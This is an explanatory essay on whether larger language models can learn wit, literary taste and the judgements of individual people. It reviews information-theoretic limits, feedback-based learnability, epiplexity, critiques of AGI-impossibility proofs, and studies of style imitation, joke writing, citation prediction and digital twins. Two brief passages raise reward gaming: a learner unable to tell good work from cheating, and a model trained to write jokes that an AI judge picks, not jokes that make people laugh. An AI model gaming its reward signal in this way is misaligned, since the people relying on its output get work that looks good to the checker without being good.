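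A model that kept learning during use, retaining what each user taught it as an employee does, would need a larger change to the recipe. Reed doubts that a laboratory could perfect such a method on its own, because researchers need a wide range of real problems to tell whether one version learns better than another. He expects most abilities outside coding to come from using models in the economy, which takes time and requires customers to share their data.

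Examples of an individual's taste can come from working with that person. An assistant that worked with one editor for a year might see her accept or reject thousands of changes, far more than any public dataset is likely to hold about her. It would also need to remember only her decisions.

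## Whether the unpredictability of human work limits its quality

Even with unlimited parameters and a copy of everything ever written, a model couldn't predict with certainty what a columnist will write next week, because some of her choices don't follow from anything in its training data. Information theory does set a hard limit on how well a model can do creative work, as some theorists conclude, but most of that limit concerns guessing what a particular person wrote, which a model doesn't need to do to write well.

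### The loss that no model can remove

Scaling curves for language models include a constant, E, that doesn't shrink as models grow. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, explains what the constant stands for. If X is what the model sees and Y is the text that follows, then

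loss = H(Y|X) + avoidable loss

H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify Y to someone who knows X and the true probabilities. The avoidable loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A perfect predictor has no avoidable loss but still has a loss of H(Y|X), so H(Y|X) is the irreducible loss.

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a model that assigns equal odds to heads and tails has a loss of 1 bit per toss. Training the model to predict the true odds can remove 0.53 bits of that loss, but the other 0.47 will remain however large the model is.

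The irreducible loss depends on what the model is given as input. Suppose a columnist chooses each week among 16 equally likely subjects. A model given only her past columns needs 4 bits to specify the next subject. If it is also given that week's front page, and this narrows the choice to two equally likely subjects, it needs 1 bit. The irreducible loss has fallen by three bits with no change to the model's parameters. A published value of E, the irreducible loss in a scaling curve, therefore applies only to the kind of text and context used in that experiment. It is also an extrapolation from models whose loss was still above it.

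### A ceiling on reliability

Majumdar uses the same quantity to define a reliability ceiling for any task:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here Y is the output a person produced, and H(Y) is its entropy before the prompt X is known. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which the prompt reduces that entropy, so R* is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes. For an arithmetic problem, R* equals 1 because the question determines the answer.

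The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else. The model turns the prompt into an internal representation and generates its output from that, and neither step gives it access to anything about this person's answer beyond what the prompt reveals. Its output therefore can't carry more information about the answer than the prompt does, whatever the model's size or design.

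Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from information that the prompt left out but could have included, such as relevant code or the user's style preferences. The subjective gap comes from information that he thinks nobody could specify even in principle, because it depends on the reader, the cultural moment or aesthetic judgement. If an output has 20 bits of entropy and the prompt supplies 10, R* is 0.5. If a fuller prompt could supply at most 6 more, R* could rise to 0.8, and the remaining 4 bits would be the subjective gap. Majumdar includes creative writing among the tasks with a subjective gap.

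He supports this with published benchmark scores and a saturation index, which is high when the best and fifth-best models score too closely to tell apart. Six of the seven writing benchmarks showed high saturation, and on most of the seven the best score was well below the maximum. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had near-perfect top scores.

This is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling. The index compares five models at one point in time, so it can't show whether larger models would score higher. Any test will look saturated if the models taking it have similar ability, especially if the test is short. Human writers may also be unable to get the maximum score on a writing test from the same judge. One of the seven benchmarks measures conversational competence, which isn't quite the same as writing.

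Majumdar also argues that errors do more damage in creative writing than in code. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the target at each of 1,000 tokens, it will stay on target throughout only once in about 23,000 attempts. In code, he says, each token depends mostly on its neighbours, so an error tends to stay local, whereas a poem's rhymes and tone link distant lines. He measured how strongly pairs of tokens depend on each other in five datasets. In code and mathematics the links were concentrated, while in news summaries and stories they were weaker and more spread out. But his sequences were only 32 tokens long, too short to show how a plot holds together. Leaving the target does no harm if the new line is equally good, and a model can revise a bad one.

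### A thousand good opening lines

Majumdar's bound is mathematically correct, but it measures how much a model's output reveals about what one person wrote. This has little to do with quality, as an invented example shows.

In one example, each of 1,024 prompts is a request for the opening line of a different story and has its own 1,024 equally good answers. A human writer picks one of the good answers at random. Specifying a line takes 20 bits, ten for the prompt and ten for the writer's choice. The prompt supplies the first ten, so R* is 0.5. A model that can produce all the good lines, and only those, will match the writer's choice once in 1,024 tries on average, and scaling can't improve that rate. But every line the model writes is good, and a second human writer would match the first no more often.

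Majumdar's measure can give the highest score to useless output. A program that only repeats the prompt keeps all ten bits of information the prompt carries about the writer's line, so it reaches the ceiling of 0.5.

As with the Wikipedia article, a model only has to learn the bits that separate good work from bad. If 34 million grammatical lines could open a given story and 1,024 of them are good, it takes about 15 bits to narrow the lines down to the good ones, and those bits may be hard to learn. Another ten bits specify which good line the writer chose, but the model doesn't need them to produce good work.

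The same distinction applies to jokes. A joke has to surprise its audience, and a model trained to predict can easily produce surprising lines by sampling continuations to which it gives a low probability. Knowing which of those lines are funny is much harder.

Majumdar makes this kind of allowance for code. A specification doesn't determine a program's exact text, because programs with different variable names or even different algorithms can satisfy it. He still puts the ceiling for code at 1, because he treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. If we treat the 1,024 good opening lines as equivalent, their ceiling also becomes 1.

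For prose, he suggests measuring equivalence by semantic similarity, which doesn't suit wit. Two good opening lines can have unrelated meanings, and a paraphrase can ruin a joke while keeping its meaning. A literary counterpart of a test suite would have to tell good lines from bad ones, and readers only partly agree on which are which. They probably agree more about clichés than about whether a bleak opening is better than a playful one.

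Majumdar also argues that no fixed checker can be perfect for a task with a subjective gap. In one step of his proof, he says that a checker that accepts every valid output gives no signal because it can't choose among them. But a checker that accepted the 1,024 good lines and rejected the other 34 million would be very useful for training.

### What the reader hasn't said

Unpredictability limits quality only when it concerns what the reader wants. Suppose seven readers in ten want a dry opening and three want a lush one, and the model can't tell from the prompt which kind of reader is asking. Its best strategy is to always write a dry opening, which pleases 70% of readers. More parameters won't change that, because the missing information isn't in the prompt. That information averages 0.88 bits per reader, and the model could get it by asking a single question.

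A human writer who knows nothing else about the reader has the same limit. The limit is fixed for a given prompt but no longer applies when the prompt changes. Majumdar proves that extra context never lowers the limit, and he counts examples, retrieved documents and better prompts as ways of raising it.

His subjective gap is more doubtful. He says that the information in it has no determinate value, yet his formula treats it as a variable with a value in each case. Two readers who disagree about a line may each have a definite opinion, and their disagreement stops mattering once the task is to please one of them. The only remaining variation is within that reader, who may laugh at a joke on Monday and not on Tuesday.

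People often have more information than the models they are compared with. A comedian can see who is laughing and change her next joke, while a model that receives only a written request can't. Seeing the audience raises the limit on how good her jokes can be that evening, and a camera would give the model some of the same advantage.

### Tasks with no usable feedback

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, also argues that the task sets the limit on progress, but bases the argument on the feedback a learner gets. Zhao, a software researcher at Queen's University in Canada, sorts tasks into five levels:

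| Level | Feedback | Expected result of scaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Impossible | The halting problem |
| 1 | Adversarial: the target moves in response to the learner | Unstable | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Depends on the amount of data | Image classification |
| 3 | Indirect: errors show up eventually, but nothing confirms a right answer | Converges without confirmation | Learning a formal language |
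| 4 | Direct: a checker can judge every output | Predictable | Compiling a program |

At level 0, right and wrong hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. For example, a learner can't tell good work from cheating if both raise every score it sees by the same amount. More data or parameters can't remove this limit.

Zhao predicts that tasks at higher levels will scale more predictably than tasks at lower ones when the model design and amount of data are the same. Systematic violations of that order would count against the theory. Zhao argues that the amount of code available can't alone explain why code has scaled well, because there is even more ordinary text, yet code generation has improved more reliably on structured reasoning.

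Wit and taste are unlikely to belong at level 0, because readers can say which of two lines they prefer. Their answers are noisy, which suggests level 2. Noise means that learning takes more data, but it doesn't limit the quality that can be reached. Zhao notes that it takes thousands of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time. Getting it right 97.5% of the time takes about 9,600 tosses. Finding out which of two jokes an audience prefers would take the same number of independent opinions if the audience splits 51 to 49, but only about 96 if it splits 60 to 40.

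Fashion may push some kinds of writing down to level 1. If a model learns a style that readers enjoy and millions of people use the model, readers may tire of the style, in which case the model's learning it will have changed what they enjoy. Human writers who find a successful style have this problem too, though on a smaller scale.

Level 3 offers a more hopeful comparison. A learner that sees only valid sentences of an unknown formal language often can't identify the language. But Zhao cites a proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that in many such cases it can still learn to produce new valid sentences, because it only has to stay inside some safe part of the language. By analogy, a model could write good openings without knowing where good writing ends and bad writing begins. Zhao also cites results showing a trade-off between validity and breadth, so a model that avoids bad writing may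 cover only a narrow range of what good writers do.

A task that no method can solve in every case may still be learnable for the cases people care about. In the halting problem, for example, no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but the programs people write are far more regular than arbitrary ones. In a 2025 competition, automated tools correctly determined whether the program would stop for all 2,057 benchmark programs, and Zhao reports that language models reached comparable accuracy.

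### Structure that a limited learner can find

The data processing inequality implies that data generated by a short program hold almost no information beyond the program and its input, so it seems that a model shouldn't be able to learn much from them. Finzi and colleagues resolve this puzzle by assuming that the learner has limited computing power.

They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the one that minimizes

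length of the program + expected bits to encode the data with it

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The second term is the randomness that such a learner can't remove. Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between a training run's loss curve and its final value. The area is large when the loss falls slowly over a long period, and small when it never falls, because the model has learned nothing, or falls at once, because there was little to learn.

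They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What happened to the loss | Randomness left | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
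| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling as compute increased | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. A learner with unlimited computing power could apply any of them and predict every row. A learner with less power has to find shortcuts, which for rule 54 include recognizing shapes that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. Running the rule creates learnable content in that a limited learner can get more structure from the rows than the rule itself contains.

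A capability with a very short description may still take many parameters, because a model without enough computation to run the short version must learn a longer one. When Finzi and colleagues gave a model enough computation to apply the cellular automaton rule 54 one step at a time, it suddenly did better, and the estimated amount of structure in the data fell sharply. They expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

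Text that stays hard to predict may still teach a model a great deal, since a higher loss can also go with more learning. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final position, so the model could work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first and the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were better at judging which side was ahead.

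Another experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting data can require more than producing it. The researchers generated sequences from eight symbols, using random probabilities for which symbol followed which. They showed the model some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The model learned to use the visible ones and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The generating program did no estimating because it could look up every probability. A model does something similar when it works out a stranger's habits from the first few paragraphs of a letter.

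Learnable structure is a tiny share of the information in natural data. Among samples of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most structure and the images the least, with more than 99% of the information in the images being random. Finzi and colleagues also derive that, with unlimited computation, the amount of structure is proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the number of tokens and β is the exponent for data in the scaling curve. With the Chinchilla study's value of 0.28 for β, ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure. By this estimate, a larger dataset always contains more structure, but each additional token adds less.

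Epiplexity includes everything worth storing in a model, including a columnist's habits if she had written enough, so it isn't the same as the shared part S in the formula S + n × r. Finzi and colleagues also stress that it doesn't measure whether the stored structure is useful for a particular task. High epiplexity for a collection of jokes would show that a model could learn a lot from them, but not that it would learn to be funny.

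None of this raises Majumdar's ceiling either. A model might discover new things about how jokes work by practising and computing for longer, but it can't find out by computation alone whether the reader wants a dry opening or a lush one.

### The Infinite Choice Barrier

A series of manuscripts claims a much stronger limit. *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (mmschlereth, 2025) presents three theorems meant to prove that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. A later part, *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (ICBTheory, 2025), bases the argument on Kolmogorov complexity. According to its abstract, many problems that involve social meaning and shifting context are "formally incompressible and thus unlearnable by any finite algorithm." If that were true, no amount of scaling could produce wit.

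The conclusion after "thus" does not follow, because a finite program can store incompressible items, as in the example of the random telephone numbers. The argument would rule out learning wit only if new jokes had almost nothing in common with old ones, which is the point in dispute.

Another problem with the claim of formal incompressibility is that a theorem rules out proving it for all but small objects. An argument from entropy would avoid the theorem, but it would require the probability distribution that social situations come from, which nobody knows.

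One commenter on *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* objected more simply that the human brain proves human-level intelligence is possible. People handle social meaning every day with finite brains. If brains work by processes that a computer could in principle reproduce, a theorem that rules out every finite algorithm also rules out people. A defender could reply that brains do something no algorithm can, but the limit would then depend on that claim, which Kolmogorov complexity does not support.

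*The Infinite Choice Barrier* also changes its standard of success partway through. A statement of the argument on LessWrong defines AGI as an algorithmic system that matches or exceeds human performance on all cognitive tasks, but its core theorem compares the system's answers with optimal ones, which people often miss too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains that an unrestricted set of tasks includes problems no algorithm can solve, so failure is certain. The set can be restricted to make success possible, but then the conclusion depends on which tasks were chosen.

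Other attempts to prove AGI impossible have similar weaknesses. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines a published proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable. The proof's introduction refers to a distribution of situations and human responses, but the proof covers arbitrary distributions, including ones nothing like human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith argued in a 2023 book that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that they showed this only for current mathematical techniques, and that a machine may not need a perfect model.

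## Evidence from writing, humour, taste and the imitation of individuals

Researchers have tested models on literary style, jokes, research taste and the opinions of particular people, which are among the capabilities sceptics most often call incompressible. A poor result can have at least four causes. The model may be too small to store the necessary information, its training data may lack that information, its training may have produced the wrong habits, or the judges may disagree about what is good. Adding parameters directly addresses only the first cause.

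### Imitating fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, which offer the country's highest degree in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of a real passage, and wrote their own version of that passage. They earned $75 per piece and had no time limit.

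The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. In the first part of the experiment, they were given the same instructions and samples as the writers. For the second part, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's passages. The passages that the test was based on were left out of the training data.

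The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers from an online panel then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. Their ratio of 8.16 for experts judging style means the experts chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74% of the time, because (0.74/0.26)² is about 8.1. The table gives all the results as percentages.

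| Readers | Question | Chose the AI when it was only prompted | Chose the AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| College-educated | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| College-educated | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The experts clearly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, but favoured the models after fine-tuning. General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' prose to the human writers'. With both groups combined, the fine-tuned models beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28.

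*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. This is probably the same experiment counted differently, because it has the same numbers of expert judges, authors and models, so it shouldn't count as a replication. The paper adds interviews, in which experts who learned they had preferred AI writing said they had lost confidence in their own judgement.

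Fine-tuning cost $25 per million tokens and generating 100,000 words cost $3, so the total per author ranged from $25 to $276, with a median of $81. An MFA writer would have charged $25,000 for 100,000 words, although someone would still have to edit the AI's raw text into a book. The cheapest run must have used under a million tokens, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an author had written and readers' preference for the AI.

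In the formula S + n × r, GPT-4o already had the shared structure S, and the books supplied the author's residual r. If a larger body of work didn't help, around a million tokens probably contain as much of r as readers can detect in 450 words. Repeating the process for a million authors would cost about $81 million, which a large company could afford. A more serious obstacle is that few people have published a million tokens.

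The copies may have learned less about each author than the results suggest, because fine-tuning also removed the model's chatbot habits. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, those that looked more like AI writing were less popular with experts, partly because they contained more clichés. Training on Rushdie's novels would teach GPT-4o both to write like Rushdie and to stop writing like a chatbot, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. But for the median author, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices by 34 percentage points on style and only 13 on quality, which suggests that the copies did learn something specific to each author.

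The fine-tuned models also had one advantage in the comparison, because they had trained on an author's complete works while the writers were given 20 excerpts. Both the models and the writers received an outline of what should happen in the passage, so the test shows little about whether a model can decide what is worth writing about, which may be a large part of a novelist's taste.

Even so, the result rules out model size as the reason the prompted models did poorly with experts. GPT-4o could write well enough to persuade them without being made larger. For short passages, the shortfall came mostly from training, and training the model on an author's own books corrected it.

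### Newer models and longer texts

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a blind quiz that compared human and AI passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. In their own study, a similar share of general readers (57%) preferred the prompted models' prose.

The quiz was easier for the AI than it sounds. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that the AI, Claude, also chose the human passages it competed against, and that some weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and charts, adds that short, isolated passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long, and that longer ones would probably favour people for now.

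*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) partly supports that expectation. Keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%) when reading closely and in 19 of 30 when reading for immersion, though the second result could easily be chance. They struggled to tell which translation was the AI's. The preference for human work is modest, but long original fiction could be harder for models because a translator doesn't have to invent a plot.

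*Know Your Author* (2026) also tested whether readers like AI prose only because they don't know where it came from. Short stories were labelled as human or AI, or left unlabelled. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The study found no sign of a large bias, though it could have missed a small one.

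### Variety lost after the first stage of training

AI stories resemble one another even when the models come from different companies. *StoryScope* (2026) found that stories from five models clustered together, apart from human fiction. A classifier using only 30 features of how a story is told separated human from AI stories with a score of about 85 out of 100. Two studies that held model size fixed found that much of the variety disappears during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The sameness may therefore not be a limit that every language model reaches regardless of size.

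Both used Olmo, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Next comes preference training, which favours the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening* (this is Zehan Li, not Bojie Li), gave four stages of a 32-billion-parameter model the opening of a story and had each continue it. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, as well as some from writing workshops and a free publishing website. One measure was how unevenly the subject shifts from sentence to sentence, since human writers tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump. For the *New Yorker* stories, the model's continuations had this much less unevenness than the human ones:

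| Stage of training | Loss of unevenness relative to human writing |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15% |
| After all stages | about 22% |

Surprise and conflict also became rarer, and neutral sentences more common. The fully trained model wrote in much the same style whichever source it was continuing, and the stylistic differences between sources were more than 90% smaller than in the human text. The gap between model and human was largest for *The New Yorker*, whose stories were furthest from the model's default style.

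In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two standard versions of post-training kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety. A third version, which skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, kept 93%.

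On story prompts, the original model produced about 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the standard models produced about 2.6. In at least one of these models, the wording became more varied even as the stories grew more alike. Most of the lost variety did not return when Karouzos and colleagues switched off the model's written reasoning, so the narrowing was in the parameters.

However, an AI judge preferred the standard models' less varied stories to the original model's in over 97% of comparisons. The version that skipped two stages kept nearly all its variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons. Post-training therefore seems to improve the typical story while making a collection of stories less varied. The AI judge may share the preference for tidy stories that post-training instils, so the 97% figure could overstate the improvement.

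If companies post-train each larger model in a similar way, its fiction could stay flat while its other abilities improve. This would be a recipe limit, and it might be part of why scores on writing benchmarks have levelled off. Neither study compared models of different sizes, so they don't show that a larger model would write more varied stories if its developers changed the recipe. Post-training also can't explain the whole shortfall, because the 32-billion-parameter model was already 8% less uneven than human writers before post-training.

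### Writing jokes

A model can recognize a good joke without being able to write one, and recent tests have tried to measure how well models write them. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to prompts such as "Tear a coupon to pieces and say one line." Human raters scored answers from models and from people of different skill levels. The models fell short of the best human answers mainly in empathy, meaning how well an answer connects with feelings and situations that people share. Empathy also correlated most strongly with how funny people found an answer.

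The study attributes this to a gap between pattern recognition and human-like cognition, but the ratings alone aren't enough to establish that. Models might lack examples of what makes people wince in recognition, or post-training might have made them too bland to use such examples. Empathy here also depends on situations many people share, so it seems more like shared structure than residual.

Many tests use AI judges because human ratings are slow to collect. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) needed 2,800 human ratings to compare seven ways of writing captions for just 20 cartoons. *HumorRank* (2026) instead ran a tournament between nine models, with other models judging which of two jokes was funnier. Two AI judges produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.889, equivalent to disagreeing on the order of only 2 of the 36 pairs of models.

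Judges that agree can all be wrong, especially if they learned from similar text. The tournament also ranks models only against one another, so the winner might be much less funny than a professional comedian.

People disagree about jokes too. In *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes based on news headlines, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs. More human opinions can average out this noise, but asking the same AI judge again mostly repeats its mistakes. A model trained on such a judge's choices may therefore learn to write jokes that the judge picks instead of jokes that make people laugh.

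Some failures were less subjective. Among the losing jokes, 69% had a weak punchline and 65% contained a cliché. A comedian would recognize both faults in a joke she had never heard, so avoiding them is a skill that applies across jokes.

These tests cover jokes and captions, so they give only indirect evidence on Gorard's suggestion that models may struggle with aphorisms. They also don't compare small and large versions of one model trained the same way, which a claim about scaling would require. The main difficulty with humour currently seems to be judging it, though missing information about the audience is another possibility. Nothing in the results suggests that models lack storage.

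### Taste that a community shares

Trained readers agree about prose more than untrained ones do. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, readers compared excerpts written by humans with excerpts from prompted models and chose which was better written. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, MFA readers scored 0.41 and general readers scored 0.08. The experts therefore shared some standards, which a model could in principle learn once and apply to many texts.

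In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had received many more citations than the other. The researchers then trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper was cited more, rewarding correct answers.

To count as correct in the test, a model had to choose the right paper twice, with the order of the two papers reversed the second time. A model that always picks the first paper scores zero, and one that tosses a coin each time scores 25%. This explains why some small models did so badly before training. The results for one family of models, Qwen2.5, were:

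| Parameters | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in model size, but by less each time. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters added 11 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion added fewer than 2. The gains would shrink anyway as models neared the best possible score, which is below 100% because citations depend partly on luck and no model can predict them all from an abstract. Accuracy also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. GPT-5.4, a much more general system without this training, scored 81.6%.

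What the models learned carried over to fields they hadn't trained on. Tong and colleagues trained a separate set of models only on computer science papers. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on physics rose from 60.3% to 79.1%, nearly matching the 79.4% of the model trained on all fields. On mathematics, it did slightly better than that model.

A newer 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, showed less transfer. Training on computer science raised its physics score from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. So some of what makes a physics paper successful may be particular to physics, but much of it is shared with other fields. This is evidence against the premise that learning one instance of taste helps little with the next.

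The skill also carried over to other kinds of judgement. After training only on citations, Qwen3-30B was 88.5% accurate, up from 76.8%, at predicting which of two papers had received higher scores from reviewers at a machine-learning conference. It did as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, although the older 32-billion-parameter model fell to 73.9% on the later papers. The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, so the models weren't simply learning which names and institutions are famous.

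Citations are an imperfect measure of taste, because papers are cited for fashionable topics and useful tools as well as for good ideas. Tong and colleagues also used one of their trained judges to train other models to propose research ideas. The larger of these models beat its original version in 81.5% of comparisons, but other AI models judged the comparisons and nobody carried out the proposed research.

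A more basic limitation is that citation counts combine the judgments of a whole community. A model can learn what researchers tend to admire without learning why one editor would reject a paper that all the others like. Models appear to learn shared taste through training, and to learn it better as they get larger. To learn one person's taste, a model would need records of that person's judgments, which citation counts don't contain.

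### Predicting groups and predicting people

Opinion surveys separate the two parts more cleanly, because many people answer the same questions. Models predict groups' answers fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and used no interviews or individual records. On one set of opinion questions, about 6% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did about equally well. On new questions, these larger models had errors of 3.7% and 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the laptop model, so scale seems to help models generalise about groups to unfamiliar topics.

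The best-known attempt to simulate individuals began in 2024. Park and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the original result as 85% when the model had the interviews and about 70% when it had only demographic facts. Both figures are relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so 85% means the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

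A revised version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw accuracies, along with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closed.

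| Method | Accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer uses no information about the individual, yet it is 75% as accurate as people's own answers on a retest. Much of a figure like 85% can therefore come from knowing what people in general think. But the interviews clearly helped, and the combined model agreed more with the person it was imitating (73%) than with a simulation that knew nothing about that person (64%).

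More interview material added little accuracy. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In five economic games with real money at stake, the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than guessing the average choice for everyone (0.28), while people repeating the games had an error of 0.21. People may describe themselves accurately and still behave differently when money is involved, in which case the interviews never contained the information needed to predict their choices.

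### What distinguishes one person from another

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated individuals, or digital twins, on questions further from the information the model already had about each person. It reports 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. Each twin's prompt included all of that person's earlier answers.

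The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for one given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9% on this measure, which gives credit for near misses. Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who scored higher than others on a question had higher-scoring twins. The average correlation was 0.20, which is weak but better than the 0.15 with demographics alone.

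A low correlation might only mean that people answer inconsistently. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated inconsistency from stable differences with data from the same pool of people, 2,057 of whom had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + person's general tendency + person's particular response to that question + noise

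The general tendency is, for example, a habit of giving high ratings to everything. The particular response is what makes someone like jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. After subtracting the average for each question, Ahn and colleagues found that the variation divided as follows:

| Part | Share of the remaining variation |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| Particular response to each question | 54.8% |
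| Noise | 38.8% |

So most of what reliably distinguishes people is how they respond to particular questions. The twins captured about a tenth of those differences, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for each person was slightly more accurate than using the model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models' predictions of personality scores often stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

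The particular responses look like the per-instance residual in S + n × r, and that residual is large. But the responses can be partly compressed using the rest of what was known about each person. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records the twins had used. In the retest data it explained 15.4% of the variation around the question averages, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The stable part of that variation was 61.2%, so the regression captured about a quarter of what could have been predicted, and the language model about 9%.

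The regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to each question. If people who worry about money also tend to dislike a certain advertisement, the regression could learn that from those answers, while the language model had to guess. This suggests that the records held useful information that the language model couldn't interpret without examples.

Fine-tuning on human answers helped only when the training covered the test questions. Park and colleagues raised an open model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other people's answers to the survey questions in the test. But the two fine-tuned twins that Ahn and colleagues examined captured less of people's particular responses than the untuned versions. Another model, trained on 170 social science studies, explained 7.6% of individual variation in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 new ones, less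 than an ordinary model without that training.

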